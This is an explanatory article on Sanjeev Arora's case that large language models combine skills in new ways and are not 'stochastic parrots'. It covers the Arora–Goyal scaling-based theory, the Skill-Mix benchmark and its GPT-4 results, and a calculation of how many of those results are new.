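# Sanjeev Arora's case that large language models are more than "stochastic parrots"

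## What the "stochastic parrots" charge says and how Arora has answered it in public

Sanjeev Arora is a theoretical computer scientist at Princeton University and the founding director of Princeton Language and Intelligence, which studies large AI models. Since 2023 he has argued in papers and public talks that large language models are more than "stochastic parrots". A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, and usually trained further to answer requests. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), before ChatGPT existed. People have since used it for at least two claims, and Arora's evidence bears mainly on one of them.

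### Next-word prediction

During training, an algorithm gives the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* uses the example "Fuel costs an arm and a", where a good model puts most of the probability on "leg". The algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, so that the right word gets a little more probability next time.

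The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, define it, up to notation, as a sum over the $n$ words $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of a text, where $P_M$ is the probability that the model $M$ assigns:

$$L(M) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \frac{1}{P_M(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})}$$

Each word adds to the loss the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the model gave "leg" a probability of 0.9, the word adds about 0.1 (with natural logarithms); at 0.01 it adds about 4.6. To write text, the trained model draws the next word at random according to its probabilities (hence "stochastic"), appends it and predicts again.

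A model generalises if it also predicts well on text outside its training data, and developers check this by holding some text back from training. Arora and his co-author Anirudh Goyal, of Google DeepMind, point out that training corpora are often so large that a model trains on each piece of text only once or a few times, and that its loss on held-out text is almost the same as its training loss. This rules out the crudest picture of an LLM, a lookup table of stored passages, because a lookup table would do well on stored text and badly on everything else. It rules out little more, because held-out text comes from the same corpus as the training text and much of it presumably resembles something there. Arora is looking for a stronger property, compositional generalisation, which is the correct use of known parts in combinations that did not appear in training.

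### The 2021 definition and two ways to read it

In the 2021 paper, Bender and her co-authors warned mainly about the energy used by ever larger models, undocumented biases in web text, and readers' readiness to take machine output as meaningful. Novelty was not their main subject. They define a language model as any system trained to predict strings of text. This includes GPT-3 and the much older n-gram models, which usually predicted each word from the five or fewer before it. On their account, the newer systems differ in the size of their training data and in how much of the world they can affect.

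Bender and colleagues give the definition while explaining why generated text looks coherent. They write that a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using "probabilistic information about how they combine", but "without any reference to meaning". They rule out meaning because a language pairs forms with meanings, and the training data contains only the forms. Human speakers have something they want to convey, and they keep track of what the listener knows. Readers are so used to this that they build a picture of the author even when the author is a stranger. On this view, they do the same with a machine's output and so supply the coherence they find in it.

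Bender had made a similar point in 2020 with a thought experiment that TIME retells in a profile of her. An octopus taps an underwater cable between two islanders and learns to predict their replies well enough to cut the cable and impersonate one of them. It still doesn't understand the conversation, so it can't help when the other islander needs advice about a bear.

The charge can be read in two ways that are easily confused. On the copying reading, an LLM only repeats what was in its training text. On the meaning reading, it handles word forms without grasping what they mean, however new its output is. The wording of the definition supports the meaning reading. So does the rest of the paper, where Bender and colleagues discuss the leaking of specific training data, such as personal details, as a separate risk that does not depend on whether the output seems coherent.

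Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, reads the passage sentence by sentence and also takes the charge to be about meaning, describing parrots as "systems that produce fluent text with no informed intention and operate without accountability". Salvaggio is sympathetic to the paper but questions parts of its argument. The paper supports its claim by saying that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Salvaggio concedes that this is easy to rebut, since much of the web is people doing just that, but replies that the data keeps the form of the sharing and loses the intent. Salvaggio has the most trouble accepting that generated text is not grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind, because companies now tune their models on human ratings of answers and so fit the text to an imagined reader.

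The copying reading has some basis, though. Bender told TIME that nobody can expect a machine-learning system "to learn stuff that's not in its training data", and a listener could fairly take that as a claim about novelty.

### Which claim Arora takes up

Arora has always described the parrot view in much the same way, as the claim that models copy their training data. In a December 2023 talk at an alignment workshop, *Emergence of Complex Skills in LLMs* (Arora, 2023), he said its holders think that models just "repeat the things they've seen in the training data". Arora and Goyal describe it as the belief that every learned behaviour was "already present somewhere in the (massive) training corpus".

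The most careful statement is in Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), *Skill-Mix*, which Arora co-wrote. *Skill-Mix* tests whether a model can write a short text on a random topic while displaying several randomly chosen skills, such as metaphor or a particular form of argument. It concedes that it is "unclear what this would mean" for a model to go beyond parrot behaviour, then gives a working definition, the "ability to correctly use combinations of skills + topic" that were absent from the training corpus. The introduction distinguishes between a model that actually understands the world and one that "at a minimum" produces something it did not see in training, and the definition requires only the latter.

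Novelty alone can't refute the 2021 definition, because stitching already allows new sequences. Suppose a model has seen only "the cat sat on the mat" and "the dog slept on the sofa", and picks each word by looking at the one before. It can produce "the cat sat on the sofa", which is not in its data, but no one would say it understands cats.

The key word in Arora's definition is "correctly". Few texts satisfy a random request for several skills at once, so a system that stitched text together haphazardly would seldom succeed. Success would therefore be evidence against the word "haphazardly" as well as against the claim that models only copy. Refuting "without any reference to meaning" would take a further argument, because a critic can grant that a combination is both new and correct and still hold that only the reader supplies the meaning, so the two camps may be arguing about different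 things.

### The link to AI risk

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, did much to make the dispute urgent in a 2023 conversation with the AI researcher Andrew Ng. Hinton said that some people believe the models understand what they are saying, while others believe they are just stochastic parrots. Until researchers agree on this, he argued, they will not "come to a consensus about dangers". Analytics India Magazine reported that the two men wanted a consensus like the one among climate scientists, and that Hinton feared outsiders would otherwise "cherry-pick opinions that suit their agendas". Yu and colleagues cite the conversation, and their list of what a good evaluation should have includes the ability to reveal the kind of novelty Hinton sought.

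Arora and Goyal write more bluntly that new behaviours appearing once a model is in use are an obvious concern for AI safety, and they call the parrot view a "contrarian view downplaying such concerns". Presumably they reason that if every behaviour were already somewhere in the training data, a developer could in principle look for the bad ones there, and the finished model would rarely do anything unexpected.

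This seems right as a description of the copying reading, but it fits Bender and colleagues poorly, since their paper is about dangers from beginning to end. In one of their examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's machine translation turned his "good morning" into "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. The hazard in that case is that readers trust fluent output, and Bender told TIME of the "danger inherent in people thinking it understands". She criticizes the warning that AI will soon become sophisticated enough to replace people. Someone who accepts the meaning reading can be as worried as Hinton, but about different things.

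### The public record, 2023 to 2026

Arora presented the theory on 15 August 2023 at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley, during a week-long workshop that Carpenter (2023), a participant, described in *Report on the large language model meeting at Berkeley*. His case was then almost entirely mathematical. He argued that, under certain assumptions, a model that predicts text better should also get better at combining skills. An appendix to the paper contained a few samples of chatbot output.

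The Skill-Mix paper came out in October, and at the December workshop Arora presented the theory and the test together. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, could often combine five skills on request, and a simple probability calculation indicated that some of the combinations were new to it. Arora concluded that "it's not a stochastic parrot". Arora also went beyond the working definition, showing a chatbot's reasonable answer to an arbitrary request about ancient Mesopotamia. Arora said Hinton had been citing this answer in interviews as an example of world models and understanding in language models, but one good answer is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

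In January 2024 Quanta Magazine presented the argument to general readers and quoted researchers outside the project. Hinton called the method "the most rigorous" he had seen for showing that GPT-4 is much more than a parrot. Sébastien Bubeck, then at Microsoft Research, said that the work showed models putting together building blocks "that have never been put together". Arora told the magazine that the work does not address whether an LLM's output is accurate; "it's arguing for originality", he said. Bender, whose phrase the article disputes, declined to comment, citing a lack of time.

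Later that year Arora spoke at a workshop of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The abstract of his talk, *Emergence of unexpected complex skills in LLMs*, adds an experiment in which researchers trained a model on examples of combined skills written by GPT-4. The model then became better at combining skills that were missing from those examples. Arora argued that this casts doubt on an implicit assumption about safety, that filtering objectionable behaviour out of the training data would keep it out of the model. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) reports an experiment of the same design on LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, a small open model. There the held-out skills were absent only from the fine-tuning, a short round of training after the original one. The original training data very probably included them, so "not seen" means only that they were not seen during fine-tuning.

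By 2025 Arora was treating the parrot view as outdated. According to the abstract of Arora (2025), *Just a Parrot?*, a non-technical talk at Princeton on 18 February, people "initially dismissed" LLMs as "mere mimics of human text". The talk was to explain how LLMs learn, reason and improve themselves. On 22 May Arora gave a fuller version to Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series with economists in its audience. In *Parrots No More*, a summary of that talk, Balsinde records two additions: metacognition, or a model's ability to name and sort the skills it uses, and self-improvement, in which a model makes many attempts at a set of problems and then trains on its own correct answers. Balsinde writes that self-improvement of this kind "wouldn't make any sense" if models were parrots.

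In the same talk, Arora gave a simpler argument against copying. He said that today's networks have about 1 trillion parameters and need about 20 trillion words of training data, so they lack the room to memorise it all. This is a good reason to think that a model must compress its training data, but it could still memorise some of it. Bender and colleagues had already pointed to work that extracted personal information from a language model.

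In September 2025 Arora spoke at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, where prize-winning mathematicians and computer scientists meet young researchers. According to Skuse, in *When the Stochastic Parrot Spoke for Itself… and Flew Away*, Arora thinks the "stochastic parrot" view should have ended when GPT-4 arrived. Arora was now challenging a different belief, "that AI is limited by its human-created training data", as the abstract of Arora, *Will There Be a Superhuman AI Mathematician?*, puts it. Arora used mathematics as the test case because a computer can check a formal proof without human help. *The path to a superhuman AI mathematician* (2025) quotes Arora's definition of such a mathematician as "one that can prove more theorems than humans have". On 24 October, at Harvard's Kempner Institute, Arora returned to metacognition. According to the abstract of Arora (2025), *LLM Skills and Metacognition*,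 it plays "a key role" in how recent models solve problems and appears to arise spontaneously.

Arora's 2026 statement is more guarded than the 2025 titles. In the abstract for a Harvard lecture on 4 March, *How could a Superhuman AI mathematician come about?* (Arora 2026), Arora asks whether AI systems can exceed the human experts who provided their training data, and calls self-improvement a "hypothesis". Arora cites Princeton's work on automated proof, including a system that had achieved the best results of its time on a set of olympiad-style proof problems, at $20 to $30 a problem. Such systems can sometimes escape what Arora calls "cognitive wells", points at which a model's reasoning gets stuck. Arora takes this as evidence that self-improvement is feasible, with "important hurdles and open questions" remaining.

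## Why better prediction should bring new combinations of skills

The mathematical half of Arora's case is the 2023 theory, which leaves out almost all of the neural network's inner workings. Arora and Goyal regard a direct analysis of training as too hard. They assume that bigger models predict text better and add two premises about what predicting text involves. From these they derive that a model's competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as its competence at single skills. A skill is any ability a reader needs to understand a text, such as resolving a pronoun or recognising a metaphor, and the theory works without a list of skills.

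### Premise 1: excess loss falls at a known rate

A scaling law is an empirical formula for how a model's loss falls as the model and its training data grow. Arora and Goyal use the Chinchilla law, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 to more than 400 training runs. For a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ words of training text (strictly tokens, which are words or pieces of words), the average loss per word is

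$$L(N,D) = A + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The constant $A$ is 1.69 in the original fit, though Arora and Goyal print 1.61. It stands for the entropy of language, the uncertainty that remains because a human writer could have continued in several ways. No model can get below it. The other two terms make up the excess loss, which comes from the model's own shortcomings. If $p$ is the true distribution of the next word and $q$ is the model's, the expected loss splits exactly into these two parts:

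$$\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{1}{q(w)} = \underbrace{\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{1}{p(w)}}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}}_{\text{excess loss}}$$

The Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and about 20 words of training text for each. The formula gives it an excess loss of about 0.25. If the number of parameters and the total amount of training text both grow tenfold, the second term of the formula shrinks by a factor of $10^{0.34} \approx 2.2$ and the third by $10^{0.28} \approx 1.9$, so the excess roughly halves, to 0.12. The total loss falls only from 1.94 to 1.81, or about 6%, because most of it comes from the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. Arora and Goyal think this explains the common puzzle of why a tiny improvement in loss goes with a large change in behaviour.

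The exact constants are uncertain, but the halving is not very sensitive to them. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points and found that the fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents, about 0.35 and 0.37, would make the excess fall slightly faster.

The fixed term is a bigger worry because it can't be measured directly from a corpus. It is estimated by extrapolating a formula, and a different formula can give a different value. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports that a rival law, fitted to computer code, has a fixed term close to zero. Nearly all of the loss would then be excess, and tenfold scaling would presumably cut that excess by much less than half. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses a substantial fixed term of 0.593 bits per byte of text. The best model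 in its comparison has a loss of 0.638, so only about 7% of that loss would be excess, but 0.593 is also an extrapolation. Arora and Goyal anticipate this objection, saying that they need only the general form of the law, in which the excess falls as a power of $N$ and $D$. If the excess falls more slowly, each step of their argument takes more than a tenfold increase in scale.

A scaling law alone is also not evidence of skills. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small neural networks on random walks, which are sequences made by hopping between the points of a randomly wired graph. Such a sequence contains nothing to comprehend beyond a table of which hops are likely, yet the loss still fell as a power law. The link to comprehension therefore has to come from the other two premises.

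### Premise 2: excess loss shows up as misunderstanding

Arora and Goyal borrow an example that the computer scientist Terry Winograd published in 1971: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Grammatically, "they" could be either group. Human readers know that demonstrations can turn violent and that councilmen dislike this, so if the sentence is followed by the multiple-choice question "Who feared violence?", their uncertainty about the answer is zero. A model split evenly between the two options has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69, all of which is excess. Language models of around 2016 were split this way.

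Ordinary text does not contain such questions. Arora and Goyal therefore assume that some unknown process could add them to any text, and that a model's average loss on them would match its excess loss in ordinary prediction to within a factor of about 1.1. They call these cloze questions, after a standard test of children's language, and allow the process to tailor them to the model. In partial support, they prove that if the excess loss at some word is $\varepsilon$, there is a two-way question about that word which the model gets wrong with probability at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. This result is much weaker than the assumption. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the bound is 32%, and the question has the form "Is the next word in list (a) or list (b)?", which tests comprehension only in a very loose sense. Some skills are also hard to test this way. Arora used irony as an example when he explained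 the theory to Quanta Magazine, but he and Goyal concede in a footnote that irony suits multiple choice badly, since one of the options explains the joke.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 benchmark tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, performance jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. This does limited damage to the theory, because a sudden jump is still an improvement, and Arora and Goyal make claims only about questions on text like the training text, not about benchmarks. But it does count against using the theory to explain benchmark scores.

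Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, are more hopeful. They rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have equal capabilities if they have equal loss, whatever their size or design. This ties ability to loss but leaves open whether a given skill improves or worsens as loss falls, because two models with equal loss could be equally bad at something that a model with higher loss did better.

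### Premise 3: each text needs a random handful of skills

The third premise is a picture of language as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Some points are skills and the others are texts, each a paragraph to a few pages long. A line joins a skill to a text if understanding the text requires the skill. In the simplest version, every text needs exactly $k$ skills, drawn independently at random.

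Winograd's sentence again motivates the argument. The hard part is the pronoun, but a reader also has to understand "because" and know something about permits, councilmen and demonstrators. Another sentence with a difficult pronoun would require a quite different set of other skills.

A model's competence at a skill is the share of texts linked to that skill whose questions the model answers correctly. Its competence at a combination of skills is the same share among texts that need all of them. This measure is deliberately strict. When a model fails on a text that needs five skills, the failure counts against all five and against all ten pairs of them, even if weakness in one skill caused it. Because of this, Arora and Goyal don't have to define what combining skills consists of.

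The assumption that skills occur independently is the weakest part of the argument. In *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) argue that complex skills build on simpler ones, that certain skills often occur together, and that a few complex combinations are common while most are very rare. They fine-tuned a small open model on 4,000 examples whose skill combinations followed a map of related skills. It scored 36.3 on a test of complex instructions, compared with 30.8 after training on randomly paired skills.

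Arora and Goyal allow some skills to be more frequent than others, and separate clusters of text for subjects such as mathematics or news. Within a cluster, however, skills are still drawn independently. Allowing unequal frequencies also weakens the result, because the theorem then covers most skills weighted by how often they occur, and the training data is most likely to have contained the most frequent combinations.

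### Why averaging is not enough

A model that fails 10% of texts may fail a much larger share of the texts for some skills. If its failures fell at random, it would fail about 10% of the texts for each skill. But the model learned from texts with the same structure, so its mistakes may depend on that structure in ways that nobody understands, and the proof has to allow for the worst case. With 1,000 skills and eight to a text, the failed 10% could include every text that needs any of 13 particular skills, leaving the model useless at all 13.

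The theorem limits how far this can go. Let $\theta$ be the share of failed texts. Then at least $1-\alpha$ of skills have at most a share $\beta\theta$ of their texts among the failures, wherever the failures fall, provided that $\beta > 1$, $\alpha\beta < 1$ and

$$H(\theta) < k\theta\left[\alpha\beta\log\beta + (1-\alpha\beta)\log\frac{1-\alpha\beta}{1-\alpha}\right]$$

where $H(\theta) = -\theta\log\theta - (1-\theta)\log(1-\theta)$. The left side reflects how many ways there are to choose the failed texts. The right side reflects how unlikely it is, for any one choice, that a random graph sends far too many lines from those texts to the same small group of skills. When the right side is larger, the improbability outweighs the number of choices. Almost certainly, then, no harmful choice exists in the graph at all, and the model's actual mistakes cannot be one.

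With $\theta = 0.1$ and $k = 8$, the inequality guarantees that, for at least 80% of skills, the model fails on no more than about 31% of the texts that use the skill. With $k = 16$, this falls to about 24%. With $k = 2$, Arora and Goyal found no usable guarantee. The result therefore depends on ordinary text using many skills at once. They predict from this that, at equal loss, a model should learn more from a college textbook than from a primary-school reader.

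### The doubling argument

Suppose a model's total loss on the questions in a text averages 0.05 across texts. Arora and Goyal count a text as failed if its total loss is at least 0.5, which happens if the model puts about 40% of its probability on the wrong answer to a single question. At most 10% of texts can fail, because a loss of 0.5 on 10% of texts is enough to bring the average to 0.05.

Making the model and its data ten times larger halves the loss to 0.025. If the texts are then joined at random in pairs, the joined texts again have an average loss of 0.05, so at most 10% of them fail. Each joined text draws on $2k$ random skills, or $k$ random *pairs* of skills. If every pair counts as one composite skill, the inequality has the same $\theta$ and $k$ as before, so the larger model gets the guarantee for pairs of skills that the smaller one had for single skills. Another tenfold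 increase extends the guarantee to sets of four, and another to sets of eight.

Joining two unrelated texts does not combine the skills in them, because the joined text contains no question that needs both halves. But the skills can be grouped in any way, so one can pair each skill with another from the same half. The guarantee then covers pairs that occur together in one text.

### More combinations than training texts

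Arora and Goyal use a counting argument against the view that models only copy. They imagine 10,000 skills and a model that is good at single skills after training on 10 billion words. A larger model trained on a thousand times as much text, or 10 trillion words, should be about as good at most sets of eight skills. There are roughly $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ such sets. A corpus of $10^{13}$ words cannot contain more than $10^{13}$ texts, and even if each text displayed a thousand different sets of eight, the corpus would cover less than a billionth of the total. A model that is competent at even 10% of the sets must therefore be competent at many that did not appear in its training text.

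The conclusion depends on the numbers, though. Quanta Magazine gave a smaller example, 1,000 skills taken four at a time, and put the number of combinations at a trillion. If order does not matter, the number is about 41 billion. A corpus of ten trillion words has 100 billion passages of 100 words, so it could in principle contain every one of those combinations.

Arora and Goyal compare the result to the "poverty of the stimulus", Noam Chomsky's argument that children hear too little speech to learn a language from it alone and so must be born with a universal grammar. A language model starts from random numbers, with no grammar built in, but on this theory it still becomes competent at combinations of skills that were missing from its data. The scaling law takes the place of the inborn grammar. Arora and Goyal describe it as a powerful bias in how models learn, and they do not try to explain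 it.

### How much the theorem proves

Much of the generalisation is already in the premises. The scaling law describes loss on held-out text. If texts draw their skills at random, held-out text is full of combinations that were not in the training text, and a model that predicts it well must already handle them. The theorem adds that this competence cannot be confined to a few skills or combinations. The argument is not circular, because researchers have measured loss on held-out text many times. But someone who thinks the models only copy should challenge the third premise, that texts draw their skills at random. If real texts mostly reuse familiar combinations, low loss on held-out text is much weaker evidence that a model can handle new ones.

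The guarantee is also narrower than claims of new abilities suggest. It covers answering questions about a text, whereas Skill-Mix requires a model to write one. It applies only to combinations no larger than those that existing texts require, so a corpus whose texts each need eight skills doesn't support a claim about nine. Arora and Goyal also state that their notion of competence does not capture changes in the distribution of texts. A request for an unusual combination of skills on an arbitrary topic is arguably such a change.

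Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the assumptions "are not crazy by any means", which seems fair. The first has good empirical support in its general form, the second is plausible for many skills but untested as stated, and the third is a simplification of a kind that often holds approximately. The conclusion might still not hold for a real model, so the experiments are important as a test of it.

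### Theories of how the combining happens

The theory doesn't explain how a network puts skills together, a gap that Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* They followed open models through training on simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and on chains of them, such as making that change and then capitalising the result. In 54 of 76 cases the chain emerged no earlier than its parts, which fits the idea that models build complex skills from simple ones. In 19 cases it emerged before one of its parts, and in three before both. Scores on chains that involved reversing a word mostly stayed at zero throughout, which is possible because the theory's guarantee covers most combinations, not all.

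Two theories from 2024 keep the random graph and add a learning process. In *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners*, Liao, Chang and Hong (2024) model a learner who picks up a new skill only from a text whose other skills the learner already knows. Each skill learned makes more texts usable, and once there are enough texts per skill (about 2.5, if texts need five skills on average), learning cascades. Abilities then appear suddenly, whereas Arora and Goyal expect gradual improvement. But Liao and colleagues define a text as understood when the learner has each of its skills, so by definition a learner who has the skills can understand new combinations of them.

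Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, address the problem more directly. In their theory, a model that has seen skill A with B often enough, and B with C, can also combine A with C. When enough such links exist, most skills suddenly join into one connected network. However, the theory assumes that models can chain A to C, which is the ability in dispute. Nayak and Varshney also derive the rule that model size and data should grow in proportion, instead of assuming it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) keeps the random links between skills and extends the approach to the computation a model uses while answering.

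In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict how fast loss falls with more data, and their derivation doesn't involve skills. It uses two measurable properties of text: how quickly the next word becomes less uncertain as the context grows (exponent $\gamma$), and how quickly the correlation between words fades with distance (exponent $\beta$, unrelated to the $\beta$ above). The predicted exponent of the scaling law is $\gamma/(2\beta)$, which closely matched the results for small models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. The skill graph could still describe well what those models learn, but it isn't needed to predict how their loss falls.

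## The Skill-Mix test and the calculation that its answers are new

Arora's group used Skill-Mix to test whether real chatbots can combine skills, as the theory predicts. OpenAI keeps GPT-4's training data secret, so a good answer doesn't show by itself that the combination was new to the model. The group relied on a separate probability calculation to argue that it was.

### The design

Yu and colleagues took 101 language skills from sources such as textbooks on logic, rhetoric and theory of mind (reasoning about what other people think). Each skill had a Wikipedia entry or listing, so every model's training data presumably covered it. They left out skills that occur in almost any text, which a model could display by accident, and skills that combine badly with others, such as situational irony. They also chose 100 rare topics, such as sewing, beekeeping and the Ottoman Empire. To discourage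 developers from training for the test, they published only ten skills and ten topics.

There are about 79 million ways to choose five skills out of 101, which makes 7.9 billion possible requests once the topic is included. With six skills there are 127 billion. For each request, the researchers gave the model a definition and an example of every skill and asked for a short, natural piece of text on the topic. They then asked it to improve its answer and keep it to at most $k-1$ sentences, where $k$ is the number of skills. At least one sentence must therefore display two skills (or one skill must run through several sentences), but otherwise the model may put the skills side by side.

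One request was for three sentences about dueling that show self-serving bias, metaphor, everyday physics and statistical syllogism, which is an argument from what is usually true to a particular case. GPT-4 wrote as a duelist who calls the fight a "dance with steel" and is as certain of victory as that a dropped object will fall. The duelist must be nimble, "just like most others of my reputation", and only an uneven battlefield could bring defeat. The answer shows all four skills but has four sentences, an error GPT-4 corrected when asked to recheck. A failed answer on the same topic contained the argument that duelists who move to the left usually win, so a left-hander should expect defeat, followed by an unrelated remark about the beauty of the arena. It lacked the required spatial reasoning. The task is hard for people too, and the researchers needed more than seven minutes on average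 for a request with four skills.

### The 2023 scores

Another language model graded the answers. It could give one point for each skill and one each for keeping to the topic, making sense and respecting the sentence limit. A model normally faced 100 requests at each value of $k$ and had three attempts at each. GPT-4 graded every attempt three times, and the majority decided each point. The full-marks rate is the share of requests for which at least one attempt earned every point. Yu and colleagues reported these rates:

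| Model and version of the test | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, basic | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, no points for a skill named in the text | 91% | 63% | 45% | 24% | 19% |
| GPT-4, strictest | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, basic | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, strictest | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, basic | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |

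The second version addresses a shortcut models sometimes took, such as writing that a character "recognized a red herring" instead of producing one. The strictest version also drops 17 common skills, each of which appears in at least 5% of passages in a large sample of training text. Quanta Magazine quoted Arora as giving a figure of 10% to 15% for six skills, which falls between GPT-4's results on the two stricter versions.

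GPT-4's decline doesn't necessarily mean that each skill became much harder to use in a larger combination. Its best attempts displayed 88% of the requested skills on average at $k=3$ and 84% at $k=6$. A model that displayed each of six skills 84% of the time, independently, would display all six about 35% of the time, not far above the observed 29%.

Success on other benchmarks was a poor guide to these scores. Xwin-LM-70B had just overtaken GPT-4 at the top of AlpacaEval, a ranking of chatbots, but its basic full-marks rate with four skills was 9%. The researchers suspected that developers of some open models had trained them on material resembling the popular benchmarks. If so, random combinations drawn from a mostly secret list were a better test of general ability with text.

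Far stronger models have since replaced all of these. The group set up a public leaderboard for new models, but the code that Yu and colleagues released lists only the ten models of 2023, and published scores for the leading models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Other researchers have mostly used the test as a tool in their own studies. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Generalization* (2024) tests DBRX-132B, an open model, on combinations of up to four skills. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) uses the ten public skills to study whether a small Llama model can combine two skills that it learned separately, with GPT-5 as the grader. Neither repeats the GPT-4 experiment, so the main result still depends on one group's measurements.

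Results on the public skills may also differ from those on the full list. In the version published at ICLR in 2024, Yu and colleagues report that GPT-4 earned full marks only 13% of the time with five public skills, against 36% on the full list. The 13% seems to come from a tiny sample (all the five-skill averages fit 15 requests, which would mean two successes), so much of the gap could be due to chance.

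### Can a model grade itself?

GPT-4 graded its own answers, which is an obvious weakness. Yu and colleagues found that graders favour models from their own family. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, the other grader, consistently gave higher marks to the smaller LLaMA-2 models, and the researchers noticed a similar but smaller bias in the GPT family. The choice of grader also greatly changed some models' scores. When requests combined two skills, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat gave itself full marks on 90% of them, while GPT-4 gave it full marks on 28%. The researchers checked samples by hand and judged GPT-4 the more reliable grader.

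Arora and his co-authors defend self-grading by arguing that marking an exam is easier than acing it. They argue that the best model can probably grade itself, as long as it has no memory of writing the answer. In their experience, GPT-4 graded combinations of a given size better than it wrote them, though they say this relationship needs more study.

Human graders were not clearly better than the mach  graders. Five researchers in language processing marked five of GPT-4's four-skill answers, 35 points in all. Their marks for a point had an average standard deviation of 0.261, while GPT-4's mark differed from the human average by 0.257 and LLaMA-2's by 0.268. So the machines were about as far from the human average as the humans were from one another. The humans were harsher about whether a text made sense, a point the machines awarded more than 90% of the time. The test was very small and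 used only GPT-4's answers, on which the two machine graders roughly agreed anyway.

The scoring rule makes lenient grading a bigger problem when real successes are rare. Because only the best of three attempts counts, a grader that wrongly gave full marks to 3% of answers would produce a full-marks rate of about 9% for a model that never succeeded. That is as high as GPT-4's strictest six-skill score. GPT-3.5's scores of zero suggest that GPT-4, as grader, didn't give full marks to plainly bad answers. But GPT-4's own failures were often near misses, which a grader could more easily mistake for successes.

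### The calculation

The researchers used RedPajama as a stand-in for GPT-4's secret training data. RedPajama is an open dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, with fewer than 50 billion sentences, built to reproduce the data behind the first LLaMA models. They took random three-sentence passages from it and had GPT-4 judge whether each one displayed a random skill or dealt with a random topic. To reduce noise, they repeated each judgment 25 times and used the majority verdict. After they removed the 17 common skills, a skill appeared on average in at most 1.44% of passages and a topic in at most 0.22%, each with 95% confidence.

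Simple counting would not be enough here. The remaining 84 skills allow about 3.1 billion five-skill requests, and a corpus of 50 billion sentences could in principle hold an example of every one. The argument depends on the skills being rare. If skills and topics occur independently, the average number of passages in the corpus that match a given request is at most

$$B_k = p_s^{\,k}\, p_t\, L$$

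where $p_s$ is the frequency of skills, $p_t$ the frequency of topics and $L$ the number of sentences, each counted as the possible start of a passage. This gives

$$B_5 = 0.0144^5 \times 0.0022 \times (5\times10^{10}) \approx 0.07, \qquad B_6 \approx 0.001$$

At most about 7% of five-skill requests can therefore have a match in the corpus, but GPT-4 succeeded on 12%. Even if it succeeded on every request that had a match, the rest of its successes must be new. If $\alpha_k$ is the full-marks rate, the new share of successes is at least $1 - B_k/\alpha_k$, which is about 43% for five skills and 99% for six. Yu and colleagues more cautiously put the new share at a third or more for five skills and a majority for six.

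Some skills are more common than others, but this doesn't undermine the bound. For a given average frequency, the expected number of matches is highest when all skills are equally common, so unequal frequencies can only lower it. Whether the skills are independent matters much more.

### How much error the calculation can absorb

The checks below are not in the paper, but most need only its published figures. They show how the guaranteed share of new combinations changes with the assumptions.

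| Assumption changed | $B_5$ | New, 5 skills | $B_6$ | New, 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | at least 43% | 0.001 | at least 99% |
| Corpus of 2 trillion tokens | 0.11 | at least 5% | 0.002 | at least 98% |
| Corpus ten times larger | 0.68 | no guarantee | 0.01 | at least 88% |
| Passages as long as the answers | 0.38 | no guarantee | 0.035 | at least 56% |
| Ten times larger and longer passages | 3.8 | no guarantee | 0.35 | no guarantee |
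| Any topic counts as a match | 31 | no guarantee | 0.45 | no guarantee |

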